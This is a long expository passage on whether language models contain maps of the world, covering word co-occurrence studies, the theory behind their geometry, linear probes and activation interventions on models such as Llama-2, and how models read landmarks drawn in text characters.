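Louwerse and Zwaan also asked 28 students in Memphis to mark the cities on a sheet blank except for two axes. The students' average positions correlated with the real longitudes at 0.81 and the real latitudes at 0.83, well above the newspaper maps' 0.29 to 0.61 for longitude and 0.32 to 0.44 for latitude. The newspaper maps also correlated with the students' maps, and Louwerse and Zwaan suggest that people may learn some of their geography from language. But two maps that resemble the United States will resemble each other anyway, so this correlation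 is weak evidence about how the students learned.

Recchia and Louwerse showed that much of the error came from the counting method. Leaving out short documents raised the average correlation to 0.66, with each of the three newspapers above 0.6. Compressing the counts to about 200 numbers per word worked better than compressing them to 300, while compressing them directly to two gave very poor maps. The researchers chose the settings that best matched the real map, so the results show how much geography the text contains, but not how much a system would find without a map to check against.

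Their most accurate method used the known locations of 1,283 US places from an atlas. For each of the 50 cities, it found the places most strongly associated with the city (those with the highest PMI), dropped any more than 600 miles from the middle of the group, and averaged the remaining coordinates to estimate the city's location. Similarly, someone who knows where San Francisco, Oakland and Berkeley are could place an unfamiliar town, Hayward, after reading a passage that mentions all four. The estimates' correlation with the real map was between 0.78 and 0.91, depending on how many associated places the method used.

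These estimates were also closer to what people believe. Recchia and Louwerse compared them with the map each student had drawn in the earlier study, and the median correlation was 0.77, against 0.54 to 0.57 for the maps made from newspaper text alone.

The average of several locations always lies among them, so averaging would place a town on an outlying headland inland with its neighbours. The method also uses only the fact that two names occur together, so it would ignore an invented town's exact distances from three cities, even if they were given.

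### How distance in the world becomes geometry in the vectors

Recent work explains mathematically why such maps appear. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from one assumption: for words that name positions in space or time, how far their co-occurrence exceeds chance depends only on the distance between them. For months, this means that January and March have the same excess as June and August. If $x_i$ is the position of word $i$, the assumption is

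$$P_{ij} = P_i P_j\,\tilde{C}\big(\mathrm{dist}(x_i, x_j)\big)$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability of the pair, $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the probabilities of the single words, and $\tilde{C}$ is any well-behaved function of distance. Dividing by $P_iP_j$ leaves only $\tilde{C}$, so PMI also depends on distance alone. (The researchers use a bounded quantity that is close to PMI and avoids the problem of infinite values.)

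Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that programs like word2vec compress the PMI table by keeping its strongest patterns. Each pattern is an eigenvector, a list with one number per word that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor, or eigenvalue, measures the pattern's strength. Each entry in a word's vector is the word's number in one of these patterns, multiplied by the square root of that pattern's eigenvalue.

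A made-up example with three equally spaced towns along a railway shows how position gets into the vectors. Suppose the association is 1 for a town with itself, 0.5 for neighbouring towns and 0.25 for the two ends of the line:

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 & 0.25 \\ 0.5 & 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.25 & 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The strongest pattern has nearly the same value for all three towns and mainly reflects that they belong together. The next is $(1, 0, -1)$. Multiplying it by $M$ gives $(0.75, 0, -0.75)$, the same pattern at three quarters of the size. The values 1, 0 and -1 are the towns' positions along the railway, measured from the middle, even though the table contains only strengths of association.

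With more words, the patterns are waves. If the words lie on a ring, like the months, and the association between words $a$ and $b$ is $C(a-b)$, then

$$\sum_b C(a-b)\,e^{ikb} = \Big(\sum_d C(d)\,e^{-ikd}\Big)\,e^{ika}$$

where $e^{ikb}$ is a compact way to write a wave that repeats faster as $k$ increases, and $d$ runs over the possible distances. The table turns the wave into the same wave, multiplied by the factor in the large brackets. This factor is the wave's strength. When association falls off smoothly with distance, slow waves are the strongest. If it falls off exponentially, Karkada and colleagues show that the size of a wave in the word vectors is proportional to

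$$\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma}{1+\sigma^2k^2}}$$

where $\sigma$ sets how far the association reaches. The first two entries of the vectors for months therefore contain the sine and cosine of a wave with one cycle per year, and these two entries place the months on a circle.

A map has edges, so its slowest patterns rise from one side to the other, roughly west to east and south to north. Later entries contain faster ripples. A linear probe can recover a coordinate such as latitude by adding several of these waves together to approximate a straight line, as a Fourier series does. According to the theory, the squared error is proportional to $r^{-1/D}$, where $r$ is the number of entries the probe uses and $D$ is the number of dimensions. Halving the squared error therefore takes about twice as many entries for a timeline ($D = 1$) and four times as many for a map ($D = 2$).

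Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with static word vectors trained on 2.72 billion tokens of Wikipedia and with activations from Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. The predicted circle for months and open curve for years appeared in both. The exact formulas require evenly spaced words. US states are not evenly spaced, so the researchers calculated the patterns for the 48 contiguous states numerically from distances alone. The main patterns in the word vectors and in the language model's activations varied slowly across the country, as the theory predicts, but the researchers made this comparison by eye. They also set aside the language model's strongest pattern because it separated states with two-token names, such as New York, from the rest.

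Perhaps the most important experiment removed the obvious source of the structure. The researchers edited the co-occurrence table so that every pair of months appeared together exactly as often as chance would predict, then recalculated the vectors. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because seasonal words carry the same information. For example, "ski" tends to appear with December and "beach" with August. A handful of these words was enough to restore the order, while number words such as "one" and "two" didn't restore it.

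If place names behave in the same way, as the researchers expect, the sceptic on The Motte described the net too narrowly when he imagined strings of stated distances between places. Place names also appear alongside foods, weather, languages and surnames, and these associations vary with location even when no sentence mentions a distance. This would help his wider case, because counting which words appear together would be enough to recover the map.

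Location is harder to recover from co-occurrence for landmarks than for states. Tokyo Tower looks like the Eiffel Tower, so writers compare the two, and their names occur together far more often than one would expect from the distance between them. Vectors for landmarks would therefore mix location with appearance, fame and purpose. Karkada and colleagues found a similar distortion in their timeline, where the many articles about the two World Wars put kinks in the curve.

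### What "it's just clustering" has to rule out

The strong form of the claim that a chatbot only clusters words defines clustering as anything a model learns from the statistics of text, including an accurate map that the model uses to answer new questions. No experiment could provide evidence against this claim, and it is compatible with the model having a world model.

In the weak form of the word-statistics explanation, a model answers from fixed associations between words, like those in the count table or in static vectors. *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) makes this version precise by representing a name or sentence as the average of its static word vectors. A linear probe on static vectors accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in the coordinates of places worldwide. Barenholtz treats such results as a lower bound for language models, because they learn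 from more text and adjust each word's activations to its context.

The weak form is precise enough to make testable predictions. An average ignores word order, so "Town A is north of Town B" and "Town B is north of Town A" have the same representation. A system limited to this average would have to pick the same town as the more northerly one for both sentences.

Negation should also be hard to recover from co-occurrence counts. The description "iron lattice tower, not in Paris" contains the word "Paris", which in the invented count table multiplies the Eiffel Tower's score by 1.76 and lowers the others. The table has no column for "not", and such a column would probably affect all the landmarks about equally. Adding "not in Paris" therefore raises the Eiffel Tower's probability from 58% to 79%, even though the phrase rules it out. A chatbot that reliably answers such a description with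 one of the other towers is doing more than adding up associations.

As Barenholtz points out, places in one country share much of their vocabulary, such as the names of its institutions and words from its language. Fixed associations should therefore sort places into countries fairly well but reveal little about where they are within a country.

Two experiments suggest that language models go beyond pairwise counts. *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2025) used transcripts of speech to children in which some tokens stand for things in the scene and others for spoken words. The researchers measured how much the presence of a thing helped a small model predict the matching word, and checked whether this benefit depended on how often the two occurred together. Early in training the models relied on co-occurrence, but later improvements no longer followed it.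 This rules out simple pair counts as the full explanation, but not more complicated statistics, which the researchers also expect to play a part.

*Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* (2024) concludes that models given further training on new facts tend to learn which words go together instead of the facts themselves. These associations are good enough for answering direct questions but not for reasoning that depends on the fact. The associations and the facts also seem to be stored in different layers. Resetting the upper layers of a model after training it on narrative text removed learned co-occurrence statistics and improved the learning of facts. The study covers only facts added to an already trained model, so the Eiffel Tower, which appears throughout the original training text, may be different. Still, it is evidence that a model can learn a fixed association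 without learning a fact it can reason with.

Disproving the weak form wouldn't prove that a model has a map, because the model could instead be using the rules of thumb from the previous section, such as one that makes "Eiffel" less likely after "not in Paris". A defender of the clustering explanation can always appeal to richer associations like these, and Barenholtz expects them to explain part of the language models' advantage over static vectors. That is reasonable, but if every success counts as a richer association, the claim becomes the strong form again.

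To avoid this, its defenders have to name something that associations can't do. They could reasonably say that associations can't include a shared position, a single quantity for each landmark that the model uses for every question about its location. Without one, the model's answers could contradict one another, as with any set of separate rules.

### Whether enough statistics amount to a map

Some people argue that word statistics and world models are not mutually exclusive. On their view, counts of words about places have some of the relation-structure that Craik required of a model, and compressing the counts brings out that structure as coordinates. A system with those coordinates has a map, even if it derived the map only from word statistics, just as an atlas compiled from travellers' reports is still an atlas.

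The cognitive science paper *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) argues that a geographical map doesn't strictly require spatial computation or a dedicated spatial memory. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that learned vectors differ from the symbols in older AI programs, which are typically arbitrary. A programmer could rename every object in SHRDLU without affecting how it stacks blocks. But the position of a word's vector reflects how people use the word, so moving it changes its similarity to the other vectors.

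Evidence that a model's knowledge came from word co-occurrence counts is not evidence that the model lacks a map. But having those statistics does not guarantee that a system has a map it can use.

In the newspaper studies, the researchers did much of the work of extracting geography from the text. Louwerse and Zwaan took the similarities between 1,225 pairs of cities and used a separate program to arrange the cities on a plane. They acknowledge that the method still couldn't distinguish their map from one with north and south reversed. Recchia and Louwerse got their best results by supplying real coordinates, which a linear probe also needs. These results establish that a person with the right tools can extract geographic information from word co-occurrence, but a language model would have to extract and apply it without those tools.

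Karkada and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models may use simple structures learned from word statistics to answer questions. For example, representing the months as a circle may help a model work out which month comes five months after November, because adding months becomes a rotation around the circle. If the model finds the answer this way, the circle is also a small model of the calendar.

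## Maps of landmarks read from a model's activations

Researchers have drawn a rough map of the United States from word co-occurrence, but they needed outside tools to do it. If a language model has its own map, its activations should contain the positions of landmarks. Several groups have looked for these positions, and a simple formula can estimate a landmark's location from the activations for its name. Critics reply that static word vectors allow a cruder version of the same estimate, and that the model may not use these positions when it answers.

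### How a linear probe works

To look for latitude, a researcher gives a model the names of many places, one at a time, and saves the activations at one layer, which are a few thousand numbers for each name. Without changing the model, the researcher then finds a weight for each number so that the weighted sum is close to each place's true latitude. These weights are called a probe, and a second set does the same for longitude.

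The usual way to choose the weights is ridge regression. If $A$ is a table with one row of activations per place, $Y$ holds the true coordinates and $W$ the weights, ridge regression finds the $W$ that minimises

$$\lVert Y - AW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term is the total squared error, and the second is a penalty on large weights. The number $\lambda$ sets how much the penalty counts. The solution is

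$$\hat{W} = (A^\top A + \lambda I)^{-1} A^\top Y$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. With only one activation number $a$ per place, this becomes $w = \sum a y \,/\, (\sum a^2 + \lambda)$. Suppose three places have activations of −1, 0 and 1, and lie 10 degrees south of the average latitude, on it, and 10 degrees north of it. Without a penalty the weight is 20/2 = 10, which fits all three exactly. With $\lambda = 2$ it shrinks to 5. That is a worse fit for these places, but when a probe has thousands of weights, keeping them small makes it harder to fit coincidences.

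Even so, a good fit proves little, so researchers set some places aside before they fit the probe. The places they use for fitting are the training items and the others are the held-out items, and only the held-out items count towards the score. That score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is a place's true latitude, $\hat{y}_i$ the probe's estimate and $\bar{y}$ the average latitude. $R^2$ is 1 if every estimate is right and 0 if the probe does no better than giving the average every time. It can also be negative, which means that the probe does worse than that.

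### The world map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of the world from a language model. They compiled a list of 39,585 places worldwide, others for the United States and New York City, and three more of people, works and headlines, each with dates. The world list contains cities, natural features and structures such as St. Peter's Basilica whose English Wikipedia articles had at least 5,000 views in three years. It therefore leans towards English-speaking countries, and the United Kingdom contributes more railway stations than any other country.

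The researchers ran each name through Llama-2, a family of text-only models from Meta with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, and saved the activations at the name's last token. For the Eiffel Tower, Tokyo Tower and Blackpool Tower, that token is probably "Tower", so a probe can distinguish them only after attention has brought in information from the earlier tokens.

On held-out places, the probes reached an $R^2$ of 0.88 for the smallest model and 0.91 for the largest. They did somewhat worse for the United States (0.80 to 0.86) and much worse for New York City (0.22 to 0.36), where most of the places are obscure. Accuracy rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the weighted sum with a small neural network raised the largest model's score only from 0.91 to 0.93, so a linear probe does nearly as well.

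Adding a prompt such as "What is the latitude and longitude of" before the name made almost no difference to accuracy. Ten random tokens before the name lowered accuracy more than Gurnee and Tegmark expected. Writing the name in capitals also lowered it, but by less than the random tokens did.

They also raised the most important objection to their own result, which is that the model might store only which country each place is in, as a set of unrelated labels. A probe could then give the label "France" a weight of 46, "Japan" 36 and "United Kingdom" 54, which are roughly the latitudes of those countries' centers. Its map would look good, but all the information about where the countries are would come from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

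To test whether the probes relied on country labels, Gurnee and Tegmark fitted them without any places from one country and then used them on that country. A probe that relied on such labels would have no weight for the missing country. They measured the error for each place as the share of other places whose estimated positions were closer to its true location than its own estimate was. Random guesses would give an error of 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probes generally put the missing country in the right direction from the others but not in the right spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence, because broader labels such as "western Europe" could have the same effect.

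Llama-2 seems to store the positions of landmarks and cities in largely the same format. A probe trained on both could succeed even if the formats differed, by adding the two together, so the researchers also trained probes without a whole type of place, such as structures. The error for the missing type rose only from 0.11 to 0.15.

These results clearly meet the first of the five conditions for a world model, that a simple function can read the information. They are some evidence for the second, that the information is arranged the way the world is. Gurnee and Tegmark call their findings basic ingredients of a world model. They expect that a fuller causal model rests on these ingredients, but they do not show it.

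### The same places with static word vectors

Barenholtz tested how much of this accuracy requires a language model. He kept the same places, the same split into training and held-out items, and the same type of probe, but replaced Llama-2's activations with the average of the static word vectors in each name. This removes everything a network computes from context. The share of variation in coordinates that the probe explained ($R^2$) was 0.50 with GloVe vectors and 0.59 with vectors from fastText, another program that produces static vectors. It was 0.88 with activations from Llama-2-7B, the smallest Llama-2 model.

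Static word vectors can encode information about where places are because some ordinary words are closer to the names of places in particular regions. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which refer to American universities. Names of southern places are closer to "dengue". The similarity of a single word to place names can correlate with the places' latitude or longitude at up to 0.45.

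As a further control, Barenholtz probed Llama-2-7B before its first layer, using the average of the input vectors for each name's tokens. $R^2$ was 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude, about the same as for static vectors. The rest of the model's accuracy must come from the processing in its layers.

Part of that work may be finding out which place a name refers to. The average of "London" and "Ontario" is a poor guide to London, Ontario, and the average of "Eiffel" and "Tower" also reflects every other tower. Karkada and colleagues observed something similar with "May". When the prompt makes clear what "May" means, the activations for the months form a better circle in later layers than in earlier ones.

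To remove this ambiguity, Barenholtz used Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own static vector. It learns each vector from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. The vector for the Eiffel Tower describes that tower alone, and no network processes the name. The table shows the results for the 5,984 held-out places with such a vector. The third column gives the correlation $r$ between estimated and true positions within countries, and the fourth gives the median error.

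| Representation | $R^2$ (latitude / longitude) | $r$ within countries (latitude / longitude) | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
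| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

Pythia-2.8B is a smaller language model than Llama-2 and was trained on less text. Barenholtz notes that the article vectors match it. They do on $R^2$, but Pythia's median error is only half as large. This is possible because $R^2$ depends on squared errors, so a few very large errors count heavily. For example, nine errors of 1,000 km and one of 8,000 km give about the same total squared error as ten errors of 2,700 km. So the positions read from Pythia are usually much more accurate than those read from the article vectors, but some of its errors must be larger.

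Llama-2-7B is better on every measure, but its map is still coarse. Its median error is larger than the distance between the Eiffel Tower and Blackpool Tower, about 665 km. An error that large can put a landmark in the wrong country, though the probe may well do better on such famous places.

### How much of the map is just countries

A high $R^2$ is weak evidence of a detailed map at this scale. Barenholtz calculated the score of a predictor that receives each place's true country and always answers with the average position of that country's training places, so it puts every landmark in France at the same point. It scored 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, higher than any probe, including the one for Llama-2-7B.

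Every representation does poorly within countries. Even Llama-2-7B's correlation of 0.36 for latitude corresponds to only about 13% of the variation. Barenholtz also replaced each of Llama-2-7B's estimates with the average estimate for the place's true country, which removes all differences within countries. This raised $R^2$ from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, because correcting the places that the probe had put in the wrong country improved the fit more than losing the detail within countries reduced it.

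The word-statistics explanation predicts this pattern, because places in the same country share so much vocabulary. A language model that uses richer associations than static vectors do would get the country right more often, even without a map.

But one of Barenholtz's controls suggests that the poor order within countries is partly due to the probe. He removed from the activations everything that a linear formula could predict from the country, then fitted a new probe to what was left. The new probe's $R^2$ was at most 0.01, as expected without the country information. Yet it ordered places within countries better than the original had, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude in Llama-2-7B. The original probe minimises total squared error, almost all of which comes from differences between countries, so it probably made little use of information about smaller distances.

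GloVe's static vectors also contain some of that information. Removing what they could predict beyond the country lowered the two correlations to 0.46 and 0.39, while removing random directions with the same amount of variation barely changed them. Llama-2-7B's activations therefore contain moderately accurate information about where places are within countries, and a linear formula applied to GloVe's vectors can't account for all of it. This supports the map explanation better than the original 0.88 did, though richer word associations could still be the cause.

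The hardest test held out a whole continent at a time, so a probe could not rely on neighbouring countries as it could in Gurnee and Tegmark's test. Every representation failed, with a negative $R^2$ for both coordinates. Llama-2-7B scored −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude. When the Americas were held out, half of the estimates for American places were off by more than 150 degrees of longitude, nearly halfway around the globe.

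A model with a real map could fail this test too. In the wave theory of Karkada and colleagues, a probe's sum of waves only has to approximate a straight line over the range the probe was fitted to. For example, $\sin x$ is within 5% of $x$ up to $x = 0.5$, but at $x = 3$ it is only 0.14. If Llama-2 holds positions in this form, a probe fitted without the Americas would misplace them even if the model had placed them correctly. Because the failure is expected with or without a map, it doesn't help to decide whether Llama-2 has one.

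The comparison has other limits, most of which Barenholtz points out. Each article vector is already tied to a specific place, while a language model has to work out the place from its name. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, which is the source of the list of places. He analysed only two of the six original datasets, the world's places and the historical figures, and his largest language model, Llama-2-7B, was a tenth the size of the largest that Gurnee and Tegmark probed. He concludes that accurate probes, even on held-out places, aren't enough to distinguish a map from word associations, but he doesn't claim that language models lack world models. He recommends that every probing study report how well static vectors do on the same items.

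His results mean that the first condition no longer separates the two explanations, because static vectors also meet it. The second condition remains partly met. The probes recover the arrangement of countries well, but they could learn it from the true coordinates they were trained on. They recover the order within countries, where labels can't help, much less well.

He also proposes testing places whose described location differs from what their names suggest. A story could say that a rich collector has moved the Eiffel Tower to a field outside Osaka. If the activations held only fixed word associations, a probe would still place the tower in France, because adding a few words to an average of word vectors changes it only slightly. If the model represents the tower's position in the story, the probe should place it in Japan.

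### A globe and a map of land and water

Latitude and longitude are the coordinates of a flat atlas, and they misrepresent some distances. Two islands on either side of the 180th meridian can be neighbours but differ by almost 360 degrees of longitude. jacob_drori (2024), in *There is a globe in your LLM*, fitted a probe to positions on a sphere instead. A place with latitude $\varphi$ and longitude $\theta$ has the coordinates

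$$(x, y, z) = (\cos\varphi\cos\theta,\ \cos\varphi\sin\theta,\ \sin\varphi)$$

in units of the Earth's radius. Using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a later model from Meta, jacob_drori found an average error of 535 miles (about 860 km), measured straight through the Earth.

He had first removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model gave the wrong answer when asked which country they were in. Removing them makes sense for studying how a model represents places it knows. But if most of the accuracy in such maps comes from getting the country right, this step also removes the places that would have produced the largest errors. The post doesn't report how accurate a map would be if it put every remaining place in the middle of its country.

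A probe can't show whether the model uses globe coordinates as well as flat-map coordinates, which is what the globe probe was meant to test. Both sets can be read from the same model, as one might expect when a probe can take a weighted sum of thousands of activations. The researcher chose the coordinates, and the model may use neither set. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that it uses something more like a mesh, in which each place is represented as a mixture of nearby reference points at several scales.

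Readers of the post disagreed about what it means. The commenter gabrielrecc suspected that very simple models would give a similar result because of statistical associations between the names of nearby places. gwern agreed that word vectors have long contained such knowledge, but pointed out that one can conclude either that language models do nothing special or that even word vectors have learned something about the world. whestler argued that such a model could supply distances between places that no text mentions together. A probe doesn't test this, since it doesn't require the model to produce a distance.

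Researchers can also draw a map from a model's answers alone. One experimenter asked dozens of models whether each point on a latitude and longitude grid was over land or water, one point at a time. Where possible, he shaded the point by comparing the probabilities of the words "Land" and "Water". At two degrees per point, a map takes 16,200 separate questions, and none of them includes the earlier answers.

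The smallest model in the Qwen 2.5 family, with 500 million parameters, answered "Land" everywhere. The 7-billion-parameter model drew separate smooth blobs roughly where the Americas, Eurasia and Oceania are. Larger models added Africa and South America, and the largest drew recognisable coastlines. Llama 3.1, a text-only model with 405 billion parameters, drew one of the clearer maps, so a model can do this without having processed pictures of the Earth.

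The blobs suggest that the models did more than memorise the coordinates of particular towns. Memorisation alone would probably produce spots of land around populated areas, with nothing reliable in between. Filling in the gaps comes closer to meeting the fourth condition, which requires answers that no text contains, because probably nobody has written down whether each of these 16,200 points is land.

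But training text contains a huge number of coordinates, in encyclopedia articles and geographical databases, and almost all of them belong to something with a name. A model could also fill in the continents by copying the answer from the nearest familiar coordinates. It would in effect have learned a map of land and water, but one that turns coordinates into a yes-or-no answer and needn't be connected to its knowledge of landmarks. It could classify the point at 49° N, 2° E as land without linking it to the Eiffel Tower.

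These maps can also underestimate what a model knows. Many people could sketch the continents from memory but would struggle to say whether 15° N, 12° E is land. A version of Qwen 2.5 trained further on code drew a much worse map than the ordinary version of the same size, though it probably hadn't lost most of its knowledge of geography. One could learn more by asking the same model to write code that draws a world map. If both maps had the same mistakes, such as a misplaced Australia, the model would probably be using the same stored knowledge for both tasks.

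### From readable to used

A probe can find information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use. Suppose the activations for "Blackpool Tower" contain an accurate latitude and longitude. When someone asks which sea is nearest, the model might still answer from a stored link between "Blackpool" and "Irish Sea". The coordinates would then be a by-product of similar places having similar activations. Changing them wouldn't affect the answer, so testing whether the model uses them requires an intervention on the activations.

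Gurnee and Tegmark searched for single neurons, the units of the small network in each layer, whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe's. They found some whose response varied with a place's location. Training on text had produced these neurons without any coordinates, so they are evidence that the model itself represents location along the probe's direction.

They then set individual neurons in Llama-2-7B to zero and looked for the passages where the model's predictions got worse by the largest amount. One neuron mattered most for predicting continents. In a passage calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe, the penalty for the word "Europe" rose by 1.97, cutting its probability to about a seventh. Another neuron mattered mostly for descriptions of climate. This is what one would expect if the model uses location, but the evidence is the ten most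 affected passages for each neuron, picked from a large body of text. They also set a neuron to a series of values and watched the answer change, but that neuron tracked time, and the answers were decades.

Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), in *More than Correlation*, tried the intervention on locations. They gave GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, sentences that named a city and ended in "is located in the country of". Halfway through the network, they adjusted the city's activations step by step until a probe gave a more accurate position or a less accurate one. Making the position less accurate reduced the share of cities for which the model named the correct country from about half to almost zero, while making it more accurate raised that share by only 0.2 percentage points.

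Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already close to the best it could do, which is hard to accept because about half of its answers were wrong. If the model derived the country from the coordinates, correcting the coordinates should have corrected many of those answers. The collapse is weaker evidence than it looks, because pushing activations far enough in a harmful direction could damage a network's predictions for other reasons. Random changes did no harm in a related experiment, which makes general damage less likely, but that experiment used a separate classifier that the researchers had trained to name the country.

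They used the same kind of classifier in an experiment similar to moving the Eiffel Tower to Blackpool. They changed the activations for Tokyo until the probe gave the position of Buenos Aires. The scores for Argentina and Brazil rose and those for Japan, China and South Korea fell, as expected if the classifier used a map. But its answer was still "Japan". Position seems to have some influence on the choice of country, but less than other information about Tokyo, such as a direct association with Japan. This partly meets the third condition. GPT-Neo is also small by current standards, and a larger model might rely on position more.

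Interventions have worked better with relations such as "above" and "left of", which matter more for how a landmark looks than for where it is. Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table", made from 61 everyday objects and six relations. Probes identified the relation almost perfectly. This is a weak result on its own, because the sentence already contains the word "above". The representation therefore wouldn't count as "learned" in Li and colleagues' sense.

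If the model represents space, the directions for "above" and "below" in its activations should be opposite, and the direction for "above and to the left" should be close to the sum of the directions for its two parts. Tehenan and colleagues found that both hold well after they reduced the activations to the few dimensions in which the relations differ most. For diagonals such as "above and to the left", the angle between the sum and the model's actual direction for the diagonal averaged about 6 degrees. In the full activations, it was about 67 degrees, not much better than the 90 degrees between two unrelated directions. This geometry is therefore a small part of what the model computes for these sentences.

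To test whether the model uses these directions, the researchers added one of them to the activations just before the model answered where an object was. The model answered with the added relation in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% for "right", 62% for "in front" and only 5% for "behind", or 74% overall. They suggest that "in front of" is harder because it is several tokens long.

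So these directions affect what the model writes, which meets the third condition in one sense. But the researchers counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the right word. Adding a direction that makes the word "above" more likely would pass this test even if the direction had nothing to do with space. Asking about a consequence of the new position could rule this out. If the intervention really puts the cup below the table, the model should also write that the table is above the cup, and that a leak from the table top would drip towards the cup.

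*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) makes it less likely that such probes depend on one fixed sentence pattern. Probes fitted to controlled descriptions of spatial layouts also worked on more natural sentences in English, French, Italian and Spanish, where the wording of the relations varied. Moving activations along the probe's directions made the correct next token more or less likely, depending on which way they were moved, and the effect was strongest in the middle layers. If "above", "au-dessus" and "sopra" share a direction, that direction can't encode just one English word, but it could still encode the meaning the translations share rather than a position in space.

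## Landmarks drawn in text characters and code

Unlike the sentences Tehenan and colleagues used, a drawing typed in characters shows which parts are above others without stating it in words. It also bypasses the vision encoder, so a language model that names a landmark from such a drawing has either worked out something about the shape from text alone or memorised the drawing.

### From drawing to string

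Here is a small lattice tower made of keyboard characters:

```
    |
   / \
   |X|
  /XXX\
  -----
 / /^\ \
/ /   \ \
```

A person sees the mast, the arch and the splayed legs at once, but the chatbot's software passes on the drawing as one string of 54 characters, including six line breaks. The string begins with four spaces, a vertical bar, a line break, three spaces and a slash. The mast is the 5th character, and the characters directly below it, down to the top of the arch, are the 11th, 18th, 25th, 33rd and 41st. The gaps between these six positions are 6, 7, 7, 8 and 8, so moving down one line in the drawing does not correspond to a fixed number of characters in the string.

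To work out what is above what, the model needs each character's column, which is the number of characters since the last line break. But it receives tokens, and one token can contain several characters, such as three spaces and a slash. If token $i$ has $\ell_i$ characters and the last line break was token $b$, then token $t$ ends in column

$$c_t = \sum_{i=b+1}^{t} \ell_i$$

The input doesn't state these lengths, so the model has to learn during training how many characters each entry in its vocabulary contains. Jia, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *ASCIIEval*, suspect that tokens are the main obstacle to recognising typed drawings. In their example, a drawing of a small dog is split into 13 tokens whose boundaries don't correspond to the parts of the dog.

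With drawing code, the model doesn't have to do this counting. SVG, a common text format for pictures on web pages, gives the position of each shape in numbers. In the code described in the first section, the left leg of the tower runs from 20 to 90 across the page as it rises, and the right leg runs from 180 to 110. To detect that the tower tapers, the model still has to subtract these positions, or do something equivalent, to find that the gap between the legs shrinks from 160 to 20.

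### How a model keeps track of its column

Counting characters helps a model predict some ordinary text. Old emails, source code and court rulings often have lines of a fixed maximum width, so a model that predicts the next token also has to predict where each line ends. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) worked out how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, using prose they wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

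The count begins in the first layer, where several attention heads each perform their own attention operation. Some of them estimate how many tokens have come since the last line break, multiply by about four (the typical number of characters in a token), and correct for unusually long or short tokens. Each head's estimate is rough, but five of them together account for 93% of the variation in the true count, and eleven heads across the first two layers account for 97%.

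The model stores the counts from 1 to 150 as activations on a twisted curve that fits almost entirely into six dimensions, rather than as one number that grows along the line. Ten features each cover part of the curve. One, for example, is active from about 35 to 55 characters, and the ranges widen further along the line.

A curve is more useful than a straight line because the model can rotate it. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the current character count so that each count lines up with a slightly larger line width. These heads respond strongly when the line is nearly full. Several heads with different offsets give the number of characters left, and later layers compare this with the length of the next word. In one example, the limit was 50 characters, the current line had 42, and the next word needed ten, so the model started a new line.

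Gurnee and colleagues then replaced the part of the activations that represented a count of 42 characters with the average for another count, and the model's prediction of a line break changed accordingly. For this one quantity, the model meets the third condition for a world model, that it uses the information it holds.

Some characters can also disrupt the count. In records of changes to source code, the characters @@ mark a place where a count may have to restart. When the researchers inserted @@ into ordinary prose, some heads attended to it as well as to the last line break, and the model predicted new lines less accurately. Most of the 180 character pairs they tried had a moderate effect, but a few that are common in code, including a double vertical bar, were as disruptive as @@. A tower drawn in text could easily have a double bar for its shaft, so the drawing itself might disrupt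 the count.

Gurnee and colleagues studied line breaks, which need less precision than drawings. An approximate column is usually good enough for placing a line break, but a splayed leg differs from a vertical one by only one column per line. The researchers' probes on the early layers were off by about five characters, more than half the width of the small tower above. The error is probably smaller near the start of a line, and later layers sharpen the estimate. The researchers also found features for the rows and columns of tables, but drawings lack the separators that mark a table's columns.

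### How well models recognise typed drawings

Jia and colleagues collected 3,526 drawings by human artists, covering 359 concepts. Annotators removed any words from the drawings and discarded near-duplicates and drawings that people couldn't recognise. For each drawing, the models chose among four answers from the same group, such as four monuments. Guessing would score 25%. Three people who each answered 100 questions averaged 98.3%.

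The researchers gave each drawing as typed characters, an image of those characters, or both. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, for models from 2024 and 2025.

| Model | Characters | Image | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 55.9 | 87.8 | 86.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 50.7 | 83.1 | 81.6 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43.4 | 82.6 | 75.4 |
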